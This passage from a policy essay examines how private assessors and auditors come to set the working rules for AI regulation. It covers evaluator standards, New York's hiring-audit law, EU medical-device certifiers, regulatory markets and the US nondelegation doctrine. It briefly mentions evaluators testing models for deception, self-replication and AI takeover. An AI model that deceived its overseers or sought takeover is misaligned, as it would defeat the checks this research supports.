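Evaluators have started to write common rules, which could spare each firm from inventing its own. The best known come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, states on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. The same report describes STREAM, a standard for what developers and evaluators should disclose about chemical and biological tests.

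In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. That would have helped with the European platform audits, where no service had two auditors. The letter also asks evaluators to publish their methods, their findings and the kind of access they had.

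These documents mostly cover who may evaluate and what evaluators must disclose, and even those rules are disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hoped to join the company could therefore pass the check. None of the forum's rules specifies whether the invented firm should use 20% as its threshold or how many attempts it should allow.

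The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers tests with repeatable methods in which no person directly scores each answer. An evaluator could use it for exercises with a clear right answer, but it does not cover METR's tests of judgement, in which staff scored the models' work.

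Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reported that the network's members were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents when they met in Seoul that month. UK AISI's list of open questions includes which measures and elicitation methods evaluators should prioritise when they are short of money, people and time. Those choices affected the invented verdict most. NIST, the US standards agency, has not tried to settle them either. In its 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, it expected to avoid specific instructions about methods because the methods were changing too fast.

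There is more agreement about disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible, including enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Some details of a hacking test will have to stay private because publishing them could help criminals. But the invented firm could safely publish that the model solved 18 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, that skilled people needed about eight hours per task, and that the firm compared the observed score with a threshold of 20%. A regulator who preferred the strict rule could then apply it in a few minutes and reach the opposite verdict.

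## How an assessor's reading becomes the working rule

Suppose no regulator repeats the calculation. The invented firm has built its hundred networks and argued for a 20% threshold, so it reuses both for its next client. A rival bidding for similar work also needs a threshold, and it copies the published one because that is easier than defending a new one. Developers learn that assessors use 20% and start running the test themselves, holding back any model that scores higher. Several years later, someone sues a developer that released a model scoring 35%. The judge has to decide whether the developer followed industry-consensus best practices, sees that the rest of the industry stops at 20%, and rules against the developer.

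Nobody with public authority considered whether 20% was right until the lawsuit, and by then the judge had no other figure to compare it with. Everyone who reused the number had a sensible reason, because it saved work or was safer than using a different one. A 50% threshold could have spread in the same way, and then the developer would probably have won.

### Legal endogeneity

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in employment law. In her theory of legal endogeneity, organisations shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to show they were complying.

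In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) describes how lawyers and personnel managers told employers what anti-discrimination law probably required. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. These spread from company to company, and managers adapted them to suit the business. Edelman calls them "symbolic structures", because a company can have them without treating anyone more fairly. Judges came to accept them as evidence that a company had obeyed the law.

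The US Supreme Court made part of this legal doctrine in 1998. In two harassment cases, it let employers defend against some claims by showing, among other things, that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Employers commonly show this by pointing to a policy and a complaints procedure.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for judicial deference, in which a judge takes a company's structures as evidence that it did not discriminate, without seriously examining them. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the people suing had little power and when judges had to rule on features of an organisation that they could not observe. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best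 Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred.

The result about unobservable features matters most for AI. A judge cannot see whether a model could run a cyberattack by itself, or whether a developer's safety review was thorough. If judges treat an assessor's report as they treated grievance procedures, they will rely on it more the harder it is for them to check.

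Court opinions are an incomplete record, though, because many disputes settle or never reach a judge. The link between deference and employers' victories is hard to interpret because an employer with a working grievance procedure may have discriminated less, in which case the judge reached the right result through poor reasoning. Stryker (2019), in *Political Economy and Working Law*, accepts that the theory has empirical support but argues that managers' versions of the law are not always harmful. A cautious employer might, for instance, adopt a stricter rule than any court would have ordered.

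Assessors also differ from the personnel managers in Edelman's account, who worked for the employers. An outside assessor can reject a structure that does nothing. But one that adopts its client's definitions makes the process worse, because a judge will probably find a signed report more convincing than a company's own policy.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a law on AI audits that private parties had to interpret. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

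The city did define the main measurement. Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) counts this standard test among the law's few successes.

Employers had much more freedom to decide whether the law applied to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software to rank applicants, and only one needs an audit. The other only has to say that it gives more weight to something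 else, such as interviews.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts during the law's first months and analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies wanted to keep it, and the city did. Auditors later told the researchers that the definition had created huge loopholes. One described clients whose first question was whether an audit was worth the money.

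Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to count how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit but argued in a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

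These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report might use no automated tool, have a defensible reason for thinking its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call such a case "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. The sample is also a poor basis for a citywide compliance rate, because it came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and 124 of them had no New York job advertised at the time.

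A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found only 44 reports by November 2024. The reports came from 31 employers and software vendors and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Companies' own decisions about whether the rules covered them probably affected compliance more than anything the auditors did. A New York employer that decides it is exempt never hires an auditor and doesn't have to publish its reasons, so nobody outside the company can see how it interpreted the law. The platforms' definitions of words such as "timely", by contrast, appeared in their audit reports, where critics could object to them.

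### How New York's auditors filled the remaining gaps

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also left auditors to choose how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One group of practitioners published its answers in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which derives audit criteria from the text of the law and the group's own experience of testing algorithms for bias. Another auditor told Groves and colleagues that it worked from the accountants' standard ISAE 3000 and draft criteria from another organisation. This is a small but direct example of one assessor adopting another's criteria.

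Auditors also seem to have reused results. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that probably included some of the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted all four audits, which covered tools from the vendor HireVue. The city lets employers pool their data, so the reuse may have been legitimate. But if the firm made a questionable choice in the shared analysis, it would have affected all four employers' reports.

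Some auditors and employers adopted practices that the rules forbid or barely allow. Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that people still inferred both from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Gerchick and colleagues also found audits that used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants.

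Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison in the city's formula. The law compares each group with the one that the tool selects most often, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined had at least one ratio above 1, generally because of this disagreement. Since auditors disagreed about a simple fraction, they will probably disagree more about what counts as "substantial compliance" with a safety framework.

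The four-fifths rule is the clearest example of an unofficial pass mark. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Even so, nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called the rule a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

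Vendors may have adjusted their tools to reach 0.8, or employers may have withheld poor results. The second explanation has better evidence. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. The larger collection looks less selective, since Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of its audits. That figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios.

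Private parties took the 0.8 threshold from federal guidance because they feared federal lawsuits. An unofficial rule can therefore start as an official number that people apply outside its original setting, without anyone deciding that it belongs there.

The city did little to correct any of this. New York State's Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called the city's efforts "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

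The judges Edelman studied accepted companies' structures as proof of compliance, whereas New York's officials mostly didn't look closely enough to accept or reject anything. An employer that had declared itself exempt could continue as before under either approach, so a private interpretation can govern behaviour even if no official endorses it.

This may be changing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and to list the automated employment tools they use. If Levine's staff start asking how much weight employers give those tools, some employers will have to defend a view of the law they have relied on for more than three years.

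### Certifiers of medical AI

Makers of medical AI in Europe cannot avoid assessors as easily. To sell most diagnostic software, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to validate their software but has no rules specific to machine learning, so the certifiers had to decide what evidence to ask for.

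Notified bodies worked out much of this together. IG-NB, an association of German notified bodies, wrote a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. In November 2024, Team-NB, the European association, adopted a version of it as a joint position paper. The questions cover a product from development to monitoring after sale. A manufacturer has to explain, for instance, where its training data came from, who labelled it and how the test data was kept separate.

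The questionnaire has no legal force, and much of it consists only of requests for information. But the certifiers also took the position that a device that keeps learning while doctors use it is not certifiable unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep it operating safely within already validated limits. They took this position because manufacturers had struggled to prove that a device that keeps changing still met the regulation.

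The effect on manufacturers is easier to predict than to measure. A company that ignores the questionnaire can expect its certifier to ask similar questions, and changing certifiers will not help much if the new one follows the same paper. The simplest way to avoid an argument about continuous learning is to freeze the model before release. But many companies would have frozen their models anyway because a fixed model is easier to test, so one could not tell from the number of frozen models how many companies changed their designs because of the certifiers.

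The certifiers acted together, so they skipped the slow stage in which one firm copies another. Collective guidance lets manufacturers read the questions in advance and gives them less reason to shop around for a lenient certifier, but it also leaves them with fewer alternatives if the shared position is wrong. Official guidance came later, in June 2025, when EU advisory groups published a document on how the device rules fit together with the AI Act. Manufacturers and certifiers could then compare the private guidance with a public one.

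### The influence of large audit firms

An interpretation can also spread because a few firms do most of the assessments. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) predicted that the "Big 4" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, could come to dominate audits of algorithms. The paper studied the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act before the first European platform audits appeared.

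Terzis and colleagues start their argument with the history of the accounting firms. The founders of two of the firms helped write an 1868 British railway law that required a form of accounting their firms specialised in. The profession has since supported many laws that require audits, while resisting laws that specify how to do them. Terzis and colleagues expect the same with algorithms, with legislators creating the duty to audit and the firms and their clients then negotiating what it means.

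In a method called "benchmark-as-we-go", a platform proposes a benchmark for its own compliance, the auditor comments on it, and the platform revises it for the next year. After several rounds, the two have settled what the law requires in practice, with little chance for users or researchers to take part. Platforms may also choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet.

Terzis and colleagues had further reasons to expect large firms to do well. The final European rules added a sentence to the draft so that auditing a platform's finances does not disqualify a firm. Large firms can also hire small specialists as subcontractors. The specialist may then soften a negative finding to win more work, or the large firm may leave the finding out of the report.

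The first platform audits confirmed part of the prediction. EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services, but they had not settled on common benchmarks, and EY's results differed sharply from Deloitte's. The firms' results may converge in later rounds, but it is too early to tell from one round.

New York's market became concentrated without the Big 4 accounting firms. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. So the danger that Terzis and colleagues describe does not depend on accountants. Any firm that gets an early lead can set what clients and competitors expect, particularly if the work requires expensive tests that a newcomer would have to build.

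Specialist evaluators have the early lead in frontier AI. Terzis and colleagues argue that an evaluator's tests reflect its view of what matters. They give METR's work on self-replicating models and Apollo Research's work on deception as examples, and mention another company that tests for fairness and privacy. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the danger of an AI takeover but not misuse. If other assessors copied METR's choice of dangers as well as its methods, they could all miss the same harm.

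Accounting firms could still enter this market. The Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" uses their profession's language, and developers already hire them for financial audits. The firms would probably need to subcontract the model tests to specialists, the kind of arrangement that worries Terzis and colleagues.

### What can stop an interpretation from hardening

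Official guidance works best when it comes early. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how US agencies filled a gap in employment law in 1978 with guidelines on how to compare groups' pass rates, what difference should cause concern, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. Employers could still set up empty grievance procedures, but for hiring tests they had official guidance to follow.

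The agencies wrote those guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests and have not produced an equivalent for machine learning. Just Security argues that companies' own documentation is now becoming the working answer. It predicts that the first courts to consider the question will probably refer back to that documentation, though it accepts that judges or regulators may reject what companies wrote. The case shows that guidance has to keep up with the technology, or private interpretation starts again while the old guidance is still in force.

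Late guidance also disrupts audits. New York changed its method for scoring tools from an average to a median while auditors were already preparing, which caused delays and extra work. If the change had come after several years of audits, it would have affected many more contracts and made earlier results harder to compare. Regulators who wait to see what the market produces may find it harder to correct.

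Enforcement can stop a bad interpretation without a new rule, as long as officials check the work themselves. The Comptroller's staff found far more in the same 32 audits than the city had, using documents that were already public. An AI regulator could likewise redo part of the analysis in a sample of assessors' reports.

A court ruling has more force, because other developers and assessors have to take account of it. But someone has to bring a case, and Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the people suing had little power. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue, so if that office accepts the assessors' view of "substantially complied", a judge may never rule on it.

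The easiest challenge to an assessor's reading comes from another assessor. In the platform audits, EY declined to judge Facebook's risk assessments during an open investigation, but FTI Consulting judged X's during one, which showed that such an audit was possible. A dissenting assessor needs the right to publish, though, and enough other income to survive losing the client.

Assessors can also make their own interpretations easier to replace. The invented firm could state that the 20% threshold is its own choice, say when it will review that choice, and also report what its verdict would be at 10% and 30%. A rival would then find it harder to copy 20% as though it were an established standard.

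### How far the process has gone in frontier AI

| Step | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| An assessor publishes a first interpretation | Observed. METR judged that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would not be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe |
| It reuses the method for other developers | Observed. METR has measured time horizons for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Rival assessors adopt it | Partly observed. Evaluators share rules on access and disclosure, but not on thresholds |
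| Developers design their models or policies to meet it | Mostly predicted. METR publishes a template for safety frameworks, which developers are free to use |
| Regulators or courts defer to it | Predicted. The Illinois audit duty does not begin until 2028 |

The observed steps mostly concern how to measure danger, and no law required METR to give a verdict when it took them. Its template comes closer to interpreting the law, because it sets out what METR takes the EU code to require. A developer that copied the template would also adopt that interpretation. The Commission could then find the same interpretation in several companies' frameworks and wrongly conclude that each company had reached it independently.

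Deference by judges is still a prediction, but some legislators have made it easier. The EU code defines best practice by what providers accept, and California's SB 53 refers to industry consensus. In Edelman's account, judges came to treat common practice as evidence of compliance over several decades, but a judge who applies these AI rules has to look at it from the start. California's SB 813 lets some audits count as evidence in a lawsuit.

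Rapid progress in AI may prevent some interpretations from becoming settled rules. A threshold such as METR's 20-hour ceiling, which was of little use a year later, has little time to become an industry custom, let alone a legal precedent. Working habits can last much longer. Assessors could replace every threshold and still let the developer choose which dangers to test, allow only one attempt at each task, or rely on documents that the company selected. Judges are also less likely to notice these habits, because a report can display its threshold prominently without mentioning them.

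## Judging whether assessors have the authority to decide

In the imagined lawsuit, the developer lost because its model scored 35% when the rest of the industry stopped at 20%. The hospitals and businesses that ransomware gangs attack had no say in choosing 20%. The firm that first chose it may have understood hacking tests better than any legislator, but knowing how to measure a risk does not give anyone the right to decide how much of it others should bear. Whether those people have good reason to accept the firm's decision depends partly on what kind of decision it is.

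### Technical choices and value choices

Competent people can settle a technical choice, such as how many tasks it takes to tell 18% from 20%, by measurement or calculation. Setting the 20% threshold itself is a value choice, because it means deciding who should bear how much risk, and for what benefit.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, trace private standards back to screw threads, telegraph coils and steel rails. When boilers kept exploding on riverboats, the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for them in 1836. It didn't need a public mandate, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with a 2021 report on bias in AI from ISO, the international standards organisation, which sets out statistical measures of bias. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, so an engineer who picks one of these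 measures takes a side in a dispute that societies normally settle through legislators, regulators, judges and juries.

Most decisions in a hacking test contain both kinds of choice. The firm's rule for passing a model is one example. With a 20% threshold, a model that would solve 15% of all tasks of this kind should pass and one that would solve 25% should fail, but chance will sometimes reverse these results. The table shows how often this happens with 100 randomly chosen tasks and one attempt at each.

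| Rule for passing | Chance of failing the 15% model | Chance of passing the 25% model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 12 or fewer (strict) | 75% | 0.1% |
| Solves 19 or fewer (observed score) | 11% | 10% |
| Solves 27 or fewer (lenient) | Under 1% | 72% |

A statistician can fill in this table but has no special qualification for choosing a row. Under the strict rule, most errors hurt developers and their customers, because the firm holds back three out of four models like the 15% one, while under the lenient rule most errors hurt the victims of hacking. Choosing the observed-score rule is also a value judgement, even though the rule looks neutral, because it treats a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm.

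A larger test would reduce both errors, but somebody has to pay for the extra networks and wait for the results. Choosing the number of tasks is therefore not purely technical, because the firm has to decide when more certainty stops being worth the extra money and time. The number of attempts similarly depends on whether the public should be protected from a patient criminal gang or only from a casual one.

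Even Mueller and Yoo (2025), who want private bodies to write AI standards, accept in *Taking Standards Seriously* that a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable.

Precise numbers can make value choices harder to notice. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Deciding which questions belong in each group requires political judgement, even though a tester can check both figures without any.

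The hypothetical firm cannot remove the value choices from its test, but it could hand some of them to a regulator by publishing the error table and letting the regulator choose the row. If no regulator will choose, the firm can state which errors it decided to risk and who would suffer from them.

### Three questions about legitimacy

A reader can judge an assessor's right to decide by asking who had a say, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the results are good. (Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.)

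In the invented case, the firm's staff had a say and perhaps the client did too, but no one represented the likely victims. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private institutions that set rules for speech, association and opportunity as having "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". To remedy this, it proposes binding public law, rules that governments and companies write together, and ways for affected people to contest and shape the rules. An assessor could adopt part of this by asking hospitals and small businesses to comment on its threshold, though commenting would give them less power than voting for whoever decides.

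The procedure was fair and open if the firm chose 20% before it saw any scores, published its reasons, answered objections, applied the same rule to every client and let a developer challenge a mistake. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons from American government agencies, argues that such requirements can partly make up for outsiders' inability to understand the reasons for a decision. That makes them especially useful for model tests, which few people can evaluate. But a fair procedure does not settle whether the firm should have been the one to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* likewise argues that when a social media company copies the procedures of courts, users may come to accept how it moderates posts without accepting its power over public debate.

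Assessors' results are hardest to judge where they matter most, in preventing catastrophes. If an assessor approved driverless cars, officials could count the crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose assessors' thresholds were so lax that a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year. There would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of ten years passing without one, and everyone might conclude that the thresholds were sound.

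The three questions should therefore carry different weight for different decisions. Good results and an open method are usually enough for a technical choice, such as which scaffold draws out a model's full ability. Who had a say matters much more when the choice is about values, such as where to set the threshold.

The authority an assessor needs also depends on the consequences of its decision. METR needed no permission to publish its judgement about a 20-hour time horizon, and anyone could ignore it. If a law barred the release of any model above that horizon, the same judgement would need public authority.

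### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose a way to give private bodies the authority to decide what AI rules require. They argue that AI regulation has a technical deficit because governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements. They say it also has a democratic deficit because governments then pass that job to industry standards bodies, so private actors end up making political choices. They think making standards bodies more open would not fix the democratic deficit, because those bodies would still not be accountable to the public.

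In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, each of which develops its own methods for achieving those outcomes. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, and can switch. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

The government might set a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. One private regulator might analyse data from the cars to find risky driving, while another might write rules for their software. The two would compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because each would lose its licence if its clients' cars crashed too often. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers to build better tools for regulation, which they think governments are badly placed to build.

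They also expect it to help across borders. For example, seven private regulators might check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups equally. Some would audit the training data, some would test the results, and one would use panels of ordinary people. Each country could license only the regulators it trusted and keep its own goals. Countries would not have to agree on one standard, and a company could reach several markets through one regulator.

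The proposal depends on keeping outcomes separate from methods. That is easy with an accident rate, but some of Hadfield and Clark's examples are much vaguer, such as "maintaining public confidence in road safety". A private regulator has to interpret that phrase before it can choose a method, so it partly decides what the required outcome is. Private regulators would then compete on safety after all, because a company could hire the one with the most lenient interpretation.

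In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI, the government wants to reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. It licenses firms to attack models to look for weaknesses, and its licensing principle is that a firm's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model is "not vulnerable" to "state-of-the-art" attempts. Experts within the licensing agency, not the firms, decide what those words mean. They give early guidance, judge the first applicants and make the principle more specific as they learn.

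This keeps the value choices in public hands only if the experts make them themselves. If the group approves whatever methods applicants bring, the applicants in effect choose the outcome. California's SB 813 runs this risk because applicants propose their own metrics to the state. The group would need to know enough to reject a weak test, but governments' lack of that knowledge was a main reason for creating the market. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical experts, though perhaps fewer, because officials would oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

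Outcomes are also harder to measure for weapons than for cars. Biological attacks are too rare for officials to compare private regulators by counting them, so the expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods, even though the market was designed to let private regulators choose their own. Having government set outcomes while private regulators choose methods therefore works best for frequent, visible harms and worst for the rare catastrophes that frontier AI laws mostly address.

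Frontier AI may also have too few developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. They cite two failures of oversight as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors. Before the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator lacked the money to oversee safety work properly. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a private regulator, though under this proposal it would face more obligations than it does now.)

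In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht fears that governments will stop trying to understand AI if private bodies do the work. Leicht was criticising the early version of SB 813, which offered developers protection from lawsuits if they followed a private body's standards. That version relied on lawsuits after harm had occurred, and Leicht doubts that lawsuits would deter people who believe their next model will transform the world and make them enormously rich. Leicht thinks only a government can step in before a reckless release.

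Hadfield and Clark's version answers part of this, because companies could not opt out and private regulators could impose requirements in advance, but the worry about government expertise remains. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditors under public oversight, argue that dividing the work prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI oversight. This is an advantage only if the public overseer is strong enough to act on the auditors' findings.

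### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would give private bodies a larger role. They want AI developers to follow voluntary standards from organisations in which companies, academics and civil society groups seek consensus. They call this a "second-best" solution. The ideal regulator would be expert, fast, accountable to voters and cheap to run, but no such regulator exists because these qualities conflict. Critics should therefore compare private standards with real governments, not with an ideal one.

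Governments have sometimes chosen bad standards. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that let law enforcement read protected messages. A researcher found serious technical flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it. Private standards have to win users. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies also compete. When Tim Berners-Lee and other developers of early web browsers lost patience with one slow organisation, they founded another, which helped the web to spread.

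Mueller and Yoo also argue against having regulators set outcomes and leave the methods to companies. AI poses many different risks, which, unlike a factory's emissions, seldom reduce to a simple number that an official can measure. Small companies would face penalties without knowing how to comply. The same objection applies to Hadfield and Clark's outcomes, although a private regulator in their scheme could at least give a small company detailed instructions.

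The case for private standards is weaker for AI safety than for Wi-Fi. People who chose Wi-Fi got the faster connection themselves. A developer that chooses a lax test for hacking ability saves money while strangers bear the risk, so its choice is weak evidence of whether the test is good. Mueller and Yoo recognise that companies may ignore standards that don't benefit them, or move to whichever organisation demands least.

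They give three reasons not to expect a race to the bottom. Companies know that the government may step in if private standards are too weak. Existing laws on discrimination, negligence and defective products still apply. And the public may turn against a company that chooses a standard industry wrote for itself over a strict one with broad support.

The threat of regulation, legal liability and public backlash are supposed to prevent lax private standards, but each has a weakness. Mueller and Yoo recommend private standards partly because American politics has become hostile to regulatory agencies, and that hostility also weakens the threat of regulation. They note that following an accepted standard can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, so a lax standard would reduce the legal pressure on companies. The public would have to notice that two standards exist and understand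 which is stricter before a backlash could occur.

Their comparison with real governments is still fair, and it applies to an assessor working to a deadline. A standard from a mixed group of experts, with published objections and replies, has a better claim to legitimacy than a number that one firm chose alone. But Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that joining a standards process takes time and money that many civil society groups lack. An assessor should therefore check who attended and whose objections changed the text, not just whether the meetings were open.

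### Standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union combines private standards with public law. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning that it sets duties and fines but leaves others to fill in the details. For high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, two private European standards organisations are writing much of that detail. Their standards will not be binding, but a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice because companies want certainty.

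European lawmakers have long used this system for the safety of products such as toys and lifts, but the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst object most to delegating decisions about rights to standards organisations, which they find "downright bizarre". They add that the Act gives people few ways to take a complaint about AI to court, so judges may get few chances to correct a bad standard.

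There are good replies, some from Kaminski and Selbst themselves. The Act calls for balanced representation in the standards process. The European Commission can reject an inadequate standard and write its own specifications. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that standards with this kind of legal effect are part of EU law and that the public must have access to them. The ruling was a real improvement in openness. In 2022, Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read ISO's 14 AI standards and agree not to share them.

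These safeguards make the procedure fairer and give a public body the final decision, but they help less if that body lacks the staff or the will to use this power. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Commission is not a human rights body and is open to political pressure. For example, more than a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI companies reportedly had a "special seat at the table", including early access to the latest text. The Commission withstood the lobbying and completed the code. But Kaminski and Selbst think a company may be able to keep following the code after a formal standard appears, which would let it choose whichever is weaker.

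### American limits on handing power to private bodies

American courts have a rule against giving government power to private bodies without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two disputes about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind everyone else in their district. The Court objected that Congress had let businesses regulate their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

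The Court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company estimates how much money a federal telephone subsidy programme needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set what phone companies pay. Challengers complained that the commission simply approved the company's figures. The Court replied that a private body may advise as long as its recommendations need an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

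The law is less settled on whether private bodies can enforce rules. Congress let a private authority investigate and punish violations of safety and doping rules in horse racing, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) able to review its penalties. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this unconstitutional because the authority could open investigations, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission, and the FTC's review at the end came too late. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, reasoning that the FTC could review every penalty and could write rules to tighten its control of the authority. Requests for the Supreme Court to hear both cases were pending in September 2026.

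The dispute matters for regulatory markets because Hadfield and Clark would let governments authorise private regulators to collect fines. If Congress adopted their scheme, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably require a federal official to control each enforcement decision. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would leave private regulators more freedom.

Some lawyers would forbid much more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are among those who have shown interest in an AI version of FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal authority must take office in set ways, usually by presidential nomination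 and a Senate vote. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed in any of these ways. The Washington Legal Foundation, where Morgan works, has made this argument in a court case, so it is one side's position and not settled law. Most cases under the clause concern government posts, so a court might first have to decide whether FINRA counts as part of the government.

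At the other extreme, Volokh (2024) doubts that a separate doctrine against private delegation exists. Courts may ask whether Congress can give a power away, whether a particular body can receive it, or whether its use will be unjust to someone. Volokh argues that none of these questions disqualifies a body merely because it is private. On this view, giving power to a competitor with a conflict of interest is wrong because it is unfair, but a disinterested private assessor might be acceptable.

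The doctrine concerns federal power, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Illinois and California AI laws are state laws, so a challenge to either would probably rest on the state's own constitution or on the general right to due process.

### The Meroni doctrine, and why advice may escape both

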